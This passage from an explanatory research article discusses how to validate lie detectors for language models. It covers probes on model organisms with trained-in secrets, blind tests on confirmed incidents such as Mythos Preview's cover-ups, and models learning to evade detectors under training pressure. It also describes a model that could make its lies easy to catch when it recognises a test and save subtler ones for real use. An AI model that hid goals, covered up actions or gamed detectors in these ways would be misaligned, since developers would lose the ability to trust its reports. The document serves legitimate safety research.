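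To compare fine-tuning with prompting, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen models the instructions they had used to create the gender secret, without any fine-tuning. The probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted models but did worse on the fine-tuned ones, probably because of the fine-tuning itself. The probe that follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design was close to chance even on the prompted models, so it seems to detect this kind of lie poorly whether it was prompted or trained in. The same was true of a classifier that judges whether a model has lied from its answers to unrelated questions.

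The comparison only partly connects trained-in secrets to strategic deception. Cooney and colleagues had models write responses under instructions, then made their model organisms by training the models to reproduce those responses without the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting models probably still resemble prompted ones, and that real lying could emerge at any stage of training.

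### Detectors fixed in advance and real incidents

A detector is most convincing when its makers can't adjust it to the test cases. They could fix the probe, the layers it reads, the follow-up question and the threshold before testing the detector on cases discovered later. If it still worked, at least some of its success would extend beyond the cases they had in mind when they built it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues came close to this with censored models, where they reused both probes and thresholds. Their hidden-goal tests were less strict because they trained a separate probe on each organism's activations and set its threshold using that organism's honest denials. Any developer with access to a model's activations could train a probe on them, but setting the threshold this way requires denials already known to be honest. A developer could ask about goals that the model almost certainly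 doesn't have, but would have to assume that honest denials of more plausible goals score similarly.

The unplanned cases would also be hard to label. Smith and colleagues warn that apparent deception in ordinary use has even more possible explanations than deception in an experiment, and that much of it may be learned habit. They still favour studying such cases because a detector that finds real misbehaviour is useful whatever the motive, and it would be hard to build one by exploiting quirks of an artificial test.

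Developers could get stronger evidence from incidents of deception they have already confirmed. One team would mix these with sessions in which the model did similar work honestly, such as using privileged files with permission. A second team, without knowing which sessions were deceptive, would apply detectors fixed in advance to the activations and rank the sessions. If the incidents ranked near the top, the detectors could probably have raised an alarm at the time. If they were scattered through the ranking, hindsight probably had a large influence on the original interpretation of the activations.

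Anthropic has examined activations from Mythos Preview's cover-ups, but its published accounts don't describe a blind comparison. Outside researchers would find one hard to run because they rarely have access to the activations of the most advanced models.

The number of incidents would limit what the study could show. If a detector catches all n of them, the lowest catch rate still plausible at the 95% level is:

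c = 0.05^(1/n)

A detector that caught seven out of seven incidents could still have a true catch rate of only 65%. To support a rate of 95%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of incident that people discover, often because the model's words or actions revealed them. The circularity therefore affects real incidents as well as model organisms.

### Models trained under pressure from a detector

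A model might also learn to avoid the detector, even without planning to, if developers reward it for answers that the detector passes. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this kind of training in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. The training can make a model more honest or teach it to get past the detector. In one example they examined closely, their detector responded mainly to whether an answer was true, but also relied to some extent on irrelevant cues.

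Researchers could test for transfer by training models against a detector and then checking them with methods not used in the training. If the models became honest, or if the other methods still caught their lies, there would be more reason to trust the detector on models that adapt to it. If the models kept lying and passed every check, catch rates measured without such training would be too optimistic. Cooney and colleagues didn't train their model organisms against detectors, but they consider this an important next step.

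### An argument about what a model believes

Even good results on all these tests wouldn't directly show what a particular model believes. Cooney and colleagues suggest connecting the results to the model's beliefs with a structured argument, which engineers use to justify safety claims. It starts with a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control". The claim is then broken into smaller claims, each with its evidence and assumptions.

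In their sketch, the main evidence is how often a detector misses lies in contests between red and blue teams. That miss rate supports a claim about a real model only under several conditions:

1. The red team's models really believed that their denials were false.
2. The models didn't behave differently because they recognised the test.
3. The red team's models were at least as hard to catch as a model from frontier training could be.

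The second condition could fail if a model recognised the contest and made its lies easy to detect there, while saving subtler ones for real use, so that its developer would trust the detector too much. Cooney and colleagues knew of no direct study of this. They think researchers might be able to train models not to do it, because a red team can check whether a lie gets past a detector. They don't know whether that training would make the models' beliefs harder to verify.

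They don't expect anyone to be able to complete this argument with high confidence today, but it is still useful for deciding what to work on. In the earlier example, the chance of a hidden goal was 1%, and the detector caught 94% of lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. If there is a 20% chance that this performance doesn't carry over to strategic deception, in which case the detector catches only 2%, the chance of a hidden goal after a clean test is 0.25%. That is about four times what it would be if the performance were certain to carry over. Improving the detector until it caught every lie in the contests would reduce the chance only to 0.20%. Halving the 20% chance to 10%, with the same detector, would reduce it to 0.16%.
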